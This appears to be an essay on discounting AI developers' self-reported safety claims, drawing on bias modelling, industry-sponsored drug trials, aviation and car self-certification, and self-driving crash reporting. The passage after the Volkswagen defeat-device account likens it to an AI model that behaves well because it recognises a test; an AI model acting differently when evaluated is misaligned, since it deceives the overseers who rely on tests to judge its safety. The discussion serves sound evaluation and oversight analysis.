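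Independent second reports are rare in AI evaluation. In *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a study of 101,955 published results, 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Safety benchmarks do better than most, since developers were the only source for 0.8% of them, but these are published benchmarks, while many claims in system cards rest on private tests. For the 180 pairs with results from both the developer and an outsider, outsiders filled in an average of 16.6% of the basic fields needed to repeat the test, and developers filled in none.

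### Adjusting a reported figure

Many safety claims are numbers, which can be too favourable to varying degrees. Medical statisticians deal with this problem in meta-analyses, where they know that some of the studies are biased and can correct for the bias before combining the results.

Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, applied such a method to eight studies of anti-D, an injection that stops some pregnant women from forming antibodies that could harm a later baby. For each study they wrote down an ideal version, free of flaws. They then listed how the real study fell short of the ideal one, which they called internal bias, and how the ideal one differed from the question that British health officials wanted answered, which they called external bias. Four assessors separately marked a range for each bias, wide enough that the true value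 was twice as likely to lie inside it as outside. In the simplest case, the correction has two steps:

*adjusted estimate = reported estimate − expected bias*

*adjusted variance = variance from chance + variance of the bias*

Turner and colleagues corrected for biases that scale with the size of the effect by multiplying instead of subtracting. Before adjustment, the combined estimate from the studies was that the injection multiplied the odds of forming antibodies by 0.28, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.46. Afterwards the figure was 0.25, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.56, and the variance, which measures how spread out the plausible values are, had almost tripled. Correcting for bias can therefore increase the estimated benefit, as it did here, because some flaws, such as false-positive diagnoses, had hidden part of the injection's effect.

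A reader can do the same for a safeguard. Suppose a developer reports that its filter blocked 970 of 1,000 dangerous requests, so that 3% got through. Chance alone gives a 95% interval of about 2.1% to 4.3%. The reader suspects internal bias, because the team that built the filter also chose the requests, and external bias, because real attackers keep trying until something works. The reader judges that the true failure rate is probably one to four times the reported rate, and most likely about double.

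Bias multiplies a failure rate, so the expected bias is subtracted on a logarithmic scale. Here that doubles the reported 3% failure rate to a central estimate of 6%. Adding the uncertainty about the bias to the uncertainty from chance widens the 95% interval to about 1.5% to 24%. The developer's claim of 97% blocked becomes an estimate of probably about 94%, and possibly as low as 76%.

A bigger test would barely narrow the interval. With 100,000 requests and the same 3% result, chance would add almost no uncertainty, but the interval would still run from about 1.5% to 23%. The remaining uncertainty comes from who chose the requests, and testing more requests of the same kind would not reduce it.

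Whether to adjust a reported figure up or down depends on the question. OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor on deliberately difficult requests, so the failure rates probably overstate how often an ordinary harmful request succeeds, though they might understate how often a patient attacker does. Comparing two models on the same test is safer than relying on a single figure, because any bias that affects both equally cancels out. It does not cancel if the bias differs between the models, as it may in the sandbox comparison of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2.

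Evidence on the size of such biases is scarce even in medicine. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes some corrections based on measurement, including a series of analyses that allowed for a 30% overestimate in the median observational study. For AI safeguards, the range from one to four times is based mostly on judgement.

### Are the inputs invented?

The 50% false-claim rate and the factor of two for the filter are guesses, and a sceptic may object to calculating with them. But someone who refuses to guess must still decide whether to act on the claim, and either choice implies a number. Repeating the developer's claim as fact implies a false-claim rate near zero, while ignoring it implies that the developer would be just as likely to publish it if it were false.

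Turner and colleagues found some evidence that judgements can be stable. When they repeated the analysis using one assessor's ranges at a time, the results were 0.26, 0.25, 0.26 and 0.31, and the last was higher largely because of a disagreement about a single study. But the four assessors were co-authors of the paper and had discussed the studies before marking their ranges. Strangers with different views of a company would probably agree less.

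It helps to give the inputs as ranges. If the reader's prior could reasonably be anywhere from 70% to 85%, and the false-claim rate anywhere from 30% to 70%, the least favourable combination gives 76% confidence and the most favourable gives 95%. A reader who needs only 75% confidence can go ahead without settling on exact inputs, but one who needs 99% cannot go ahead on this claim with any inputs in these ranges.

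Readers whose requirement falls between those limits can turn the calculation round. They ask how often the developer would have to make this claim falsely before their decision changed. The break-even rate is the true-claim rate multiplied by the prior odds and divided by the odds the reader needs. With a true-claim rate of 95%, it works out as follows:

| Confidence before the claim | Reader needs 90% | Reader needs 95% | Reader needs 99% |
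|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16% | 7.5% | 1.4% |
| 80% | 42% | 20% | 3.8% |
| 90% | already there | 45% | 8.6% |

The confidence a reader needs depends on how much they would lose if the claim were false compared with what they would gain if it were true. A bank that would lose nine times as much from a faulty safeguard as it would gain from a working one needs odds of at least 9 to 1, or 90% confidence, that the safeguard works. If it started at 80%, it only has to judge whether a developer in this position would publish this claim about a dangerous model more or less than 42% of the time, rather than estimate the exact rate. That is still a judgement, but people can debate it using evidence such as how hard the capability is to elicit or who ran the tests.

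A regulator who considers a wrong clearance 99 times as bad as a wrong refusal must be 99% confident that the capability is absent. From the same starting point, the break-even rate is 3.8%. If the developer's tests miss the capability one time in ten, the claim cannot justify clearance, however honest the developer is. In that case, the regulator can ask for a better test instead of debating the company's motives.

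## Starting rates from drug makers' reports on their own products

We have no good measurement of how often AI developers publish unwarranted reassuring claims about their models, but medical researchers have measured something similar for drug companies, which also test their own products and profit from good results. Universities and governments often test the same products, and regulators hold results that never reached a journal, so researchers can compare a company's reports with other people's findings or with the company's own data. These comparisons are a starting point for estimating a false-claim rate.

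### Sponsored and independent studies

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funders. It gives the results as risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27 means that sponsored studies reached a favourable result 1.27 times as often as the others.

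| What the study reported | Ratio | 95% interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | moderate |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | very low |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | low |

The evidence on harms is so limited that sponsors might report favourable results anywhere from a third less often than others to almost three times as often.

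A standard checklist of flaws would have given a reader no reason to trust the sponsored studies less. Lundh and his co-authors found no difference in how the two groups assigned patients to treatments and followed them up, or in whether they reported outcomes selectively. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and staff from knowing who receives which treatment. But the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results only 0.83 times as often as those of the other studies did, so some of the bias came from how companies described what they had found.

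In *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021), the philosopher Sergio Sismondo explains how companies can bias a trial that passes the usual checks. A trial can have flawless randomisation, for example, and still compare a new drug with too weak a dose of an old one. The sponsoring company and its contractors usually design the trial, run it, analyse the data and draft the article. They choose the rival treatment, the doses, the patients, the length of the trial and the outcome that counts as success. Across its published trials of the painkiller Vioxx, Merck used most of these choices to make the results look better.

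The ratios might also have an innocent explanation, since companies mostly pay to test drugs they already expect to work. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addressed this by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs with different funders. The antidepressant Effexor came out ahead of Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by its maker, Wyeth, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs, a product looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial.

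Selective publication explained most of that gap. Trials with results that favored the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published, and the gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. She found no sign that sponsors had chosen the dose, trial length or mix of patients to favor their drugs, though she could check only the characteristics that trial reports recorded. Her findings conflict with Sismondo's account less than they seem to, because she compared trials that used the same rival drugs. Her 49% therefore leaves out whatever companies gain by choosing a weak rival, and she found that they do choose weaker ones.

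Newer work suggests the pattern has lasted. Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues (2023), in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, examined 600 trials, 409 of them with some company funding. The conclusions favoured the sponsor's product in 89% of those 409 trials, including 92% of those funded only by companies and 80% of those with other funders too. These percentages do not show how many of the conclusions were wrong, and doctors probably cite successful trials more often than failures.

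Siena and colleagues also found that trials funded only by companies were more likely than the rest to publish a full protocol (92% against 72%), but that outsiders could already get the data from only one of the 303 trials.

*Conclusions of clinical trials assessing monoclonal antibodies and sponsored by pharmaceutical industry* covers 82 trials. Their conclusions favoured the drug in 81% of trials where the funder controlled the data and the decision to publish, and in 63% where it did not. With so few trials, chance could explain the difference. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, still cites the 2017 ratio of 1.34.

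### What the regulator knew and the journals did not

Comparing a company's report with the company's own data is a better test. In the United States, a company must register every trial it intends to use in an application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the drug regulator, and specify its methods in advance. It must later submit the raw data, which FDA statisticians analyse themselves. A company therefore cannot easily hide a failed trial from the FDA or pick a more flattering outcome afterwards.

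Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's verdicts on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the journal reports. (Erick Turner is not the Turner of the anti-D study.) Someone who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA judged that 51% had. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, made the same comparison for 30 trials of four newer drugs. The table gives the counts for both groups.

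| FDA's verdict on the trial | Published as a success | Published as not a success | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older drugs: positive (38) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Older drugs: negative or questionable (36) | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Newer drugs: positive (15) | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Newer drugs: not positive (15) | 2 | 7 | 6 |

All 11 misleading articles on older drugs presented some positive finding as if it were the main one. Nine left out the failure on the outcome that the company had chosen in advance, and two gave it less prominence. These articles and the missing trials made the drugs look more effective than they were. The average effect, measured in standard deviations of difference from a placebo, was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an inflation of 32%. The inflation for individual drugs ranged from 11% to 69%. Turner and his co-authors could not tell whether companies had withheld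 the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

For the newer drugs, the effect was 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals, so the absolute gap had halved. The gap disappeared when the analysis included only doses the FDA had clearly approved. Turner and colleagues think rule changes played a major part. In 2004 the leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and a 2007 law made public registration compulsory for many trials. Oostrom likewise found a smaller sponsorship effect after the journals' rule took effect. But companies had also faced lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants, which may have changed their behaviour anyway. Enforcement of the law was also lax, with more than $5 billion in fines uncollected.

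### Study 329

Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in depressed adolescents, is an example of a company misreporting harm. SmithKline Beecham, now GlaxoSmithKline, sponsored the trial, and a 2001 article presented the drug as safe and effective for these patients. According to McHenry (2010), *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a writer at a medical communications company had produced every draft of the article from a summary of the sponsor's report, with limited input from the academics named as authors. SmithKline Beecham then sent the article to doctors who were prescribing paroxetine to young people, a use regulators had not approved.

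In 2004 the attorney general of New York sued the company for consumer fraud, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data. Independent researchers later obtained the original case report forms, on which trial staff record what happens to each patient, for 34% of the 275 participants. *Sharing Individual Participant Data* reports that they found some events classified as "mood lability" in the original analysis that should have been classified as "suicidality", a more serious category. They concluded that the trial had not shown that the drug worked or that it was safe.

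Nobody could have found this by reading the 2001 article closely, because it counted the events under a milder name, and readers needed the patients' forms to see that the name was wrong. Such problems can last for decades. In their 2026 review, *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, Gong, Zeng and colleagues relied on data they could verify at the source, because reanalyses had exposed major reporting problems in influential trials.

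### Fields where the pattern is weak or reversed

Company-sponsored studies sometimes report smaller benefits than other studies. In *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, Krauth, Anglemyer and colleagues (2014) found that animal experiments on statins, the cholesterol drugs, showed an average benefit of 1.99 standard deviations without company money and 0.73 with it. They suggest that companies gain from caution at this stage, because an overrated drug goes on to expensive human trials and fails there. Once the drug is in human trials, companies gain from optimistic results, which help to sell it.

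If that explanation is right, the bias depends on what the company will use the result for. The same AI developer might be rigorous when using a test to decide whether to spend more on training a model, and more generous when the result goes into a launch document. The statin evidence is limited because only three of the 63 studies had company funding alone. Despite their more modest results, the company-funded studies also drew more favourable conclusions, with 18 of the 19 favouring the statin, against 21 of the 28 studies with other funders.

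The evidence from surgery fits an effect of company funding that varies in size better than it fits no effect, though surgery is often cited as a field with no clear effect. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* (Probst, Grummich and colleagues, 2014) lists 11 earlier studies of surgical research, five of which found a statistically significant link between company funding and positive outcomes. In five of the other six, company-funded studies still had more positive outcomes, and some samples were too small to be conclusive, including one of 23 trials. The exception was the study of head and neck cancer, in which 35% of company-funded trials had positive outcomes, compared with 51% of the rest.

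The evidence from heart medicine is similarly uncertain. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates*, a study of cardiovascular trials, found that company involvement made no measurable difference to the size of the reported benefit. Only 12% of the trials had no company funding, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest bias.

### From drug trials to a likelihood ratio

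Cochrane's 1.27 compares sponsored studies with independent ones, so it is not a likelihood ratio, which would compare true claims with false ones. But it can help to estimate one. If 100 of 200 drugs work, and independent researchers report favourably on 95 of those and 20 of the rest, their likelihood ratio is 4.75. Sponsors who reported favourably 1.27 times as often would do so for 146 drugs. If 95 of those drugs worked, the other 51 would not, and the sponsors' likelihood ratio would be only about 1.9.

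A modest-sounding difference can therefore remove more than half the weight of a favourable report. But the figures for the independent researchers are invented, and the calculation assumes that both groups test equally good drugs. Oostrom found that companies tend to test better drugs, so they deserve some of their extra favourable reports.

The FDA comparison gives a likelihood ratio more directly, because it shows which trials actually succeeded. For the older antidepressants, 37 of the 38 successful trials were published as successes (97%), and so were 11 of the 36 others (31%). The ratio of these rates is 3.2. For the newer drugs it is 7.5, but this is based on two misleading publications among 15 trials. One more such publication would have lowered the ratio to 5, and one fewer would have doubled it to 15.

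These rates can replace one of the previous section's guesses, that a developer's staff would hide one bad finding in six. The older antidepressant trials suggest nearly one in three, and the newer ones about one in eight. The guess was closer to the newer rate, which comes from companies under registration rules that AI developers do not face.

### Adjusting the ratio for AI

An AI developer has at least as much control over its safety tests as a drug company has over its trials. It chooses the questions, decides how hard to push the model, grades the answers and writes the summary. Staff could misgrade answers, much as events were mislabelled in Study 329, because they must decide whether a partly helpful answer about a pathogen counts as help. A developer can also run a test and leave it out of the system card, just as a drug company can leave a trial unpublished.

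AI safety claims lack two of the protections that improved drug reporting. Outsiders have no register of the tests a developer planned, so they cannot count the missing ones as Turner did, and no regulator routinely receives and reanalyses the raw results. Developers also seldom say publicly in advance what result would count as failure. Mowshowitz, for example, complained that Anthropic had not explained what kind of number would have crossed its CB-2 threshold. The equivalent in a drug trial would be failing to specify the primary outcome.

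The FDA figures also leave out errors in the trials themselves, because they count only cases in which a published article misrepresented a trial. Errors of this kind matter a great deal for AI. Suppose a developer's tests miss a capability 20% of the time, and the developer misreports 31% of the cases it does detect. The false-claim rate is then 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.31, or about 45%. With a true-claim rate of 97%, the likelihood ratio is about 2.2. If the tests miss the capability 40% of the time, as in the earlier example, the ratio falls to about 1.7.

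Another reason the ratio of 3.2 may be too favorable to sponsors is that 22 failed trials were never published, so they could not become false claims. A developer whose system cards always have a section on biology cannot omit a bad result as quietly, and must either admit it or present it as good. If 7 of the 22 unpublished trials had also been published as successes, the false-claim rate would have been 50% and the ratio 1.9.

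AI developers' claims about released models are easier to check than drug makers' claims about their products. A late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average, according to Oostrom, whereas anyone with an account can question a released model, so a plainly false claim about it may face a counterexample within days. This justifies some reduction in the discount where ordinary users could find the problem, little where only experts could, and none where the claim concerns a model that the company uses only internally.

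A likelihood ratio of about 2 is therefore a reasonable starting point for a developer's claim that its model lacks a dangerous capability, with 1.5 and 3 as plausible limits. A reader who was 80% confident that the model could not guide an untrained person through making a pathogen would become 89% confident after reading the claim, or 86% to 92% across the plausible range. Claims that a safeguard works can start nearer 3, because they resemble claims that a drug works, where the medical evidence is strongest. Claims that something harmful is absent are more like reports on side effects, for which the Cochrane review had only four papers.

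## What aircraft and car makers' self-certification shows

Aircraft and car makers do part or all of the regulator's checking themselves, which is called self-certification, whereas drug makers have to persuade a regulator before they can sell a new medicine. AI developers do much the same as aircraft and car makers when they test a model and declare it fit for release. For aircraft and cars, though, outsiders can compare the makers' declarations with decades of crashes, recalls and road tests.

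The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve every new airliner design, but it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the work on its behalf. The manufacturer pays them, but they are supposed to put the interests of the FAA and the flying public first. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a report by aviation regulators from several countries, describes such delegation as common worldwide because it gives regulators expertise to draw on. The reviewers thought even extensive delegation need not compromise safety, provided the regulator stays closely involved.

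Car makers in the United States have more freedom. Each company certifies that its own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve them before sale. The agency later tests a sample and can order recalls. European authorities do approve car models before sale, but largely based on tests that the manufacturer arranges and pays for.

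### The Boeing 737 MAX

The MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how the plane handled close to a stall, when the wings lose lift. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle at which the plane meets the air. In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. Both times a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 346 people.

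The most detailed account of how the plane passed certification is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it, and it is harshly critical of both Boeing and the FAA. But it relies heavily on Boeing's own emails and records, and the regulators' review agrees with it on the main points.

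In 2013 Boeing staff worried that regulators might demand more checks and more pilot training if the company emphasised that MCAS was new. They planned to keep using the name internally but describe the software to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed to the plan.

Boeing's original design let MCAS move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speeds and in conditions that airliners seldom meet. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted activation within four seconds, and it did not rate the failure as hazardous enough to need a second sensor. This lower rating let Boeing avoid more complex safety assessments, according to Insurance Journal's (2020) summary of an official investigation.

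Boeing already had evidence against the four-second assumption. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in successive versions of an internal document but never told the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to. In 2015 another employee with FAA authority asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The following year an engineer assured a colleague that MCAS would shut down immediately if the sensor reading was faulty, but it did not shut down in either crash.

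In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing redesigned MCAS because the MAX was handling badly near stalls at lower speeds. The new version worked at those speeds and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, four times as far as before. About three hours after managers approved the change, a Boeing pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety assessments to reflect the redesign. Insurance Journal reports that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about MCAS's wider range, but Boeing had not pointed it out to the agency's certification engineers.

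Meanwhile, the FAA gave up chances to notice the problem itself. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. It had kept approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it handed the first to Boeing in December. In January 2017 it rejected a draft of the second because some information needed correcting, and at the same time let Boeing approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the plane that March. The Columbian, a newspaper in Washington state, reported that the FAA first analysed MCAS in detail in January 2019, after the Lion Air crash.

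Investigators blamed the certification process as well as Boeing. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that the Department of Transportation's inspector general attributed the FAA's "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS partly to limits in the agency's own guidance. The FAA relied on the manufacturer to identify which changes were significant, according to a later article in The Columbian.

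Few of Boeing's statements to the FAA were plainly false. The company told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it had repeatedly mentioned MCAS to regulators and described it as new, and the committee's staff accept that some documents did so. A draft FAA review after the first crash found gaps in the information Boeing had supplied but no breach of the rules. The committee's staff could not tell whether Boeing had left things out to deceive or through poor judgement. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted one of them.

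Anyone who asked only whether Boeing had followed the certification process would therefore have been told yes, which was mostly true. The safety assessment was still inadequate because parts of it described an earlier version of the software. Such an assessment is almost worthless as evidence about the version on sale, even if its authors were honest, because its contents would be the same whether or not the later change was dangerous. An AI developer can also change a model or its safeguards after testing, so a reader of a system card should check which version the tests covered.

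Even after the crashes, when the FAA tested the repaired MAX, Boeing inappropriately influenced simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, according to staff of the Senate Commerce Committee.

### The door plug and the FAA's position in 2026

In January 2024 a panel known as a door plug blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that the four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened it to let others repair some rivets, and nobody had recorded the removal.

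Letting Boeing approve its own work only partly explains this failure. Each new plane needs an airworthiness certificate in addition to design approval, and the FAA had been issuing those certificates for the MAX itself since 2019. Its inspectors also failed to notice that the bolts were missing, because they saw nothing in the paperwork that would have led them to check. Having a regulator sign the certificate adds little if the manufacturer still supplies the records behind it and those records are incomplete.

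By 2026 the FAA was gradually returning powers to Boeing. In July, after an eight-month review, it restored the company's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX and 787 aircraft (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). In October it approved the MAX 10, the largest version of the MAX, in the first approval to apply the whole of a 2020 law that reformed certification (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). The approval also set a deadline of October 2029 for changes across the MAX fleet to the system that measures the plane's angle to the air. The first MAX 10 deliveries are expected in 2027, according to KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines* (2026). The FAA has kept some checks for itself, including an audit that Boeing must complete before it can deliver planes from a new production line and increase output (Johnsson and Ostrower,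 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

The MAX is an exception in a very safe industry. Airlines worldwide flew about 40 million flights in 2024 and had seven fatal accidents, according to the International Air Transport Association, their trade body. Regulators had delegated some of the work of certifying most of those aircraft to manufacturers. But the figures do not show that manufacturers' statements are accurate, since trained crews, maintenance, independent accident investigators and confidential reports from pilots also prevent crashes.

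The safety record mainly gives the reader a high prior that a new airliner design is sound. Suppose 99% of new designs are. A reader would be 99% confident in a new one before its manufacturer said anything, and an assurance with a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise that only to 99.5%. Almost all of the confidence comes from earlier aircraft that worked in much the same way. A novel component such as MCAS therefore deserves a lower prior than the rest of the plane, and a new AI model with abilities that no earlier model had deserves a lower prior for the same reason.

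### Fuel consumption, defeat devices and an ignition switch

Fuel consumption is better evidence about self-reports than famous failures, which cannot show how often self-reports are wrong because people remember only the cases that went wrong. Researchers have measured the gap between official and real fuel consumption across the whole European market. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that new cars used about 8% more fuel on the road than in official tests in 2001, and 39% more in 2017. Much of the increase came from car makers learning to exploit loopholes in the test procedure.

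A stricter test began replacing the old one in 2017. The gap shrank, but the council found that it then grew from about 8% for cars registered in Germany in 2018 to 14% for those registered in 2022. The European Commission now also collects readings from cars' onboard fuel meters. Its first report, in 2024, covered some 600,000 vehicles from 2021 and found that petrol cars used about 24% more fuel than their official figures and diesel cars 18% more.

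Plug-in hybrids' real fuel consumption averaged 3.5 times the official figure, mainly because owners charged the battery and drove on electricity less often than the rules assumed. The makers could therefore report the test result correctly and still mislead buyers. Turner and colleagues corrected for this kind of error, external bias, in the anti-D studies. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, calculated from later meter data that hybrids registered in 2023 used almost five times the official figure. The EU began phasing in a less generous assumption about charging in 2025.

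An unreliable figure becomes useful once its bias is known. A buyer in 2017 who added 39% to the official fuel consumption would have been about right for an average car. Nobody has collected comparable real-world measurements for AI safeguards, so readers still have to guess how much to discount developers' claims about them.

Volkswagen went beyond exploiting loopholes by installing software in its diesel cars, known as a defeat device, that recognised official emissions tests and switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving cars fitted with portable measuring equipment. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and carried out a recall that did not solve the problem. It admitted using the software in September 2015, after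 regulators threatened to withhold approval of its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. A German court convicted four former managers and engineers in May 2025.

More laboratory tests of Volkswagen's cars would have produced more false reassurance, because the cars recognised each test. The same difficulty arises when an AI model behaves well because it has recognised a test, although Volkswagen's engineers wrote the behaviour deliberately. The researchers found the problem by measuring the cars in ordinary use. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is monitoring what it does for real customers, and developers hold almost all of that data.

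Ignition switches in several of General Motors' small cars could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. Engineers learned of the problem in the early 2000s, but the company wrongly classified it as a matter of customer convenience, so it did not trigger the American legal requirement to report a safety defect within five working days of identifying one.

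In 2006 a General Motors engineer approved a better ignition switch without changing the part number, which misled the company's later investigators. An expert working for the family of a woman who had died found the difference by taking old and new switches apart. General Motors began its recall in 2014, and its compensation fund eventually accepted 124 deaths. The company's own inquiry blamed incompetence and neglect, and found no deliberate cover-up. NHTSA, the US car safety regulator, had also received complaints and crash data, but twice decided against a formal investigation.

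The General Motors case resembles Study 329, where a milder label hid suicidal events. In both, what had to be reported depended on how the company's staff labelled what they saw. An AI developer that must report "critical" incidents will face the same temptation to label them as something milder.

### Three reporters of automated driving

Tesla, Waymo and Cruise have all published claims about the safety of automated driving, but they differ greatly in how much outsiders can check.

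Tesla reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, in the third quarter of 2025. It compared this with a US average of one crash for every 702,000 miles, which makes Autopilot look nine times safer. The comparison favors Autopilot because drivers use it mainly on highways, where crashes per mile are rarer, and because Teslas are newer than the average American car. Tesla also counts only crashes that set off an airbag or a similar restraint, while the national figures include milder ones.

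The last point alone could explain most of the difference. NHTSA noted in 2024 that airbags deploy in about 18% of crashes that police record. If the national figure covers all such crashes, the comparable national rate is about one airbag crash per 3.9 million miles, and Autopilot's advantage falls from nine times to 1.6 times. NHTSA also found that Tesla does not learn of every Autopilot crash, because some cars fail to transmit data.

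Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, used earlier Tesla figures to compare Autopilot with Teslas that people drove themselves with other safety features on. Autopilot appeared to reduce crashes by 43%. The reduction shrank to 10% once he adjusted for road type, and became an 11% increase once he adjusted for drivers' ages. His adjustments rest on other people's driving data, so they do not prove that Autopilot is more dangerous, but they do show that Tesla's published figures are not enough to tell whether it is safer or more dangerous.

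In late 2025 Tesla began publishing figures that separate highways from other roads, which meets part of the criticism. But it has claimed confidentiality for the crash descriptions in its reports to NHTSA, so the public cannot read what happened.

Waymo, the driverless taxi company, publishes a file of its crashes that outsiders can match to its reports to NHTSA. It says that in 127 million miles, through September 2025, its cars had 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same places. But critics can dispute some of the choices behind the human benchmark, such as how to allow for crashes that nobody reports to the police.

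An analysis with the insurer Swiss Re avoids some of those choices by counting liability claims. In 25.3 million miles of driving, Waymo had 11 claims for damage or injury, against about 104 expected from human drivers. Waymo employees helped write the study, so it is not fully independent, but Waymo could not choose which accidents people filed claims for.

Even this record leaves rare outcomes uncertain. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death. Crash figures also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. In late 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo cars illegally passing stopped buses, including several times after Waymo had updated its software to prevent this. Waymo recalled the software that December,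 and federal accident investigators opened an inquiry in January 2026.

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, a rival that General Motors owned. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, although more than 100 employees knew of it by the time managers briefed officials the next day. Cruise said it had shown California's regulators a full video of the accident, but they said they had not seen the dragging. California suspended the company's permits within weeks of the accident.

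Cruise's lawyers later concluded that poor internet connections had interrupted some of the video calls and that managers had relied on the video to show the dragging instead of describing it aloud. Even by that account, Cruise did not mention the dragging in anything it wrote to officials. The company later admitted submitting a false report, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

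NHTSA has required crash reports from companies with automated cars since 2021, though it loosened some of the rules in 2025. Cruise still omitted the worst detail, but the requirement gave officials a written statement to compare with the video. The omission came to light within weeks, while the ignition switch defect took a decade or more.

### What made some reports reliable

The cases are too few, and differ in too many ways, to show exactly how much each safeguard contributed. The table lists five conditions that recur across these cases and how far frontier AI meets each at the end of 2026.

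| Condition | Where it helped, or was missing | Frontier AI at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can count outcomes | Present for fuel use and Waymo's crashes | Partly, for everyday faults in released models |
| Outsiders can get raw data | Present for EU fuel meters; missing for Tesla's mileage | Only a few assessors, with redactions |
| Companies must report incidents | Present for Cruise; General Motors' label avoided the duty | New and narrow |
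| The technology is mature | Present for most airliners; missing for MCAS | No |
| False reports bring penalties | Present in every industry here | Some, with a short record |

The threat of penalties did little by itself to prevent cheating. Volkswagen risked heavy fines but cheated for years because it did not expect anyone to measure its cars' emissions on the road. A company is more likely to report carefully when it expects others to obtain the same data, so outside access and measurement probably matter more than the size of the fine.

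Incident reporting is the condition that has changed most recently for AI. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents. California's definition mostly covers events that cause death or injury, and the state's first anonymized public summary is not due until 2027, so readers cannot yet use these reports to check a particular system card.

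Measurable outcomes will be the hardest condition for AI developers to meet for their most important claims. Waymo can accumulate miles of driving, but a developer that says its model will not help anyone build a biological weapon has no comparable data, and waiting for attacks to supply it would be unacceptable. Months without a disaster are weak evidence of safety when disasters would be rare even with a dangerous model.

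The conditions vary by claim, so the discount should too. The drug trials suggested likelihood ratios of 1.5 to 3. A ratio of 3 suits a claim about how often a released model refuses ordinary harmful requests, because thousands of users can contradict a false claim within days. The ratio should start at 1.5 for claims about a model that only the developer's staff use and for claims that depend on how the developer classified an incident. If the developer has changed the model since testing it in a way that could affect the result, the ratio should be close to 1 until the developer repeats the test.

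## Adjusting for the developer's own record

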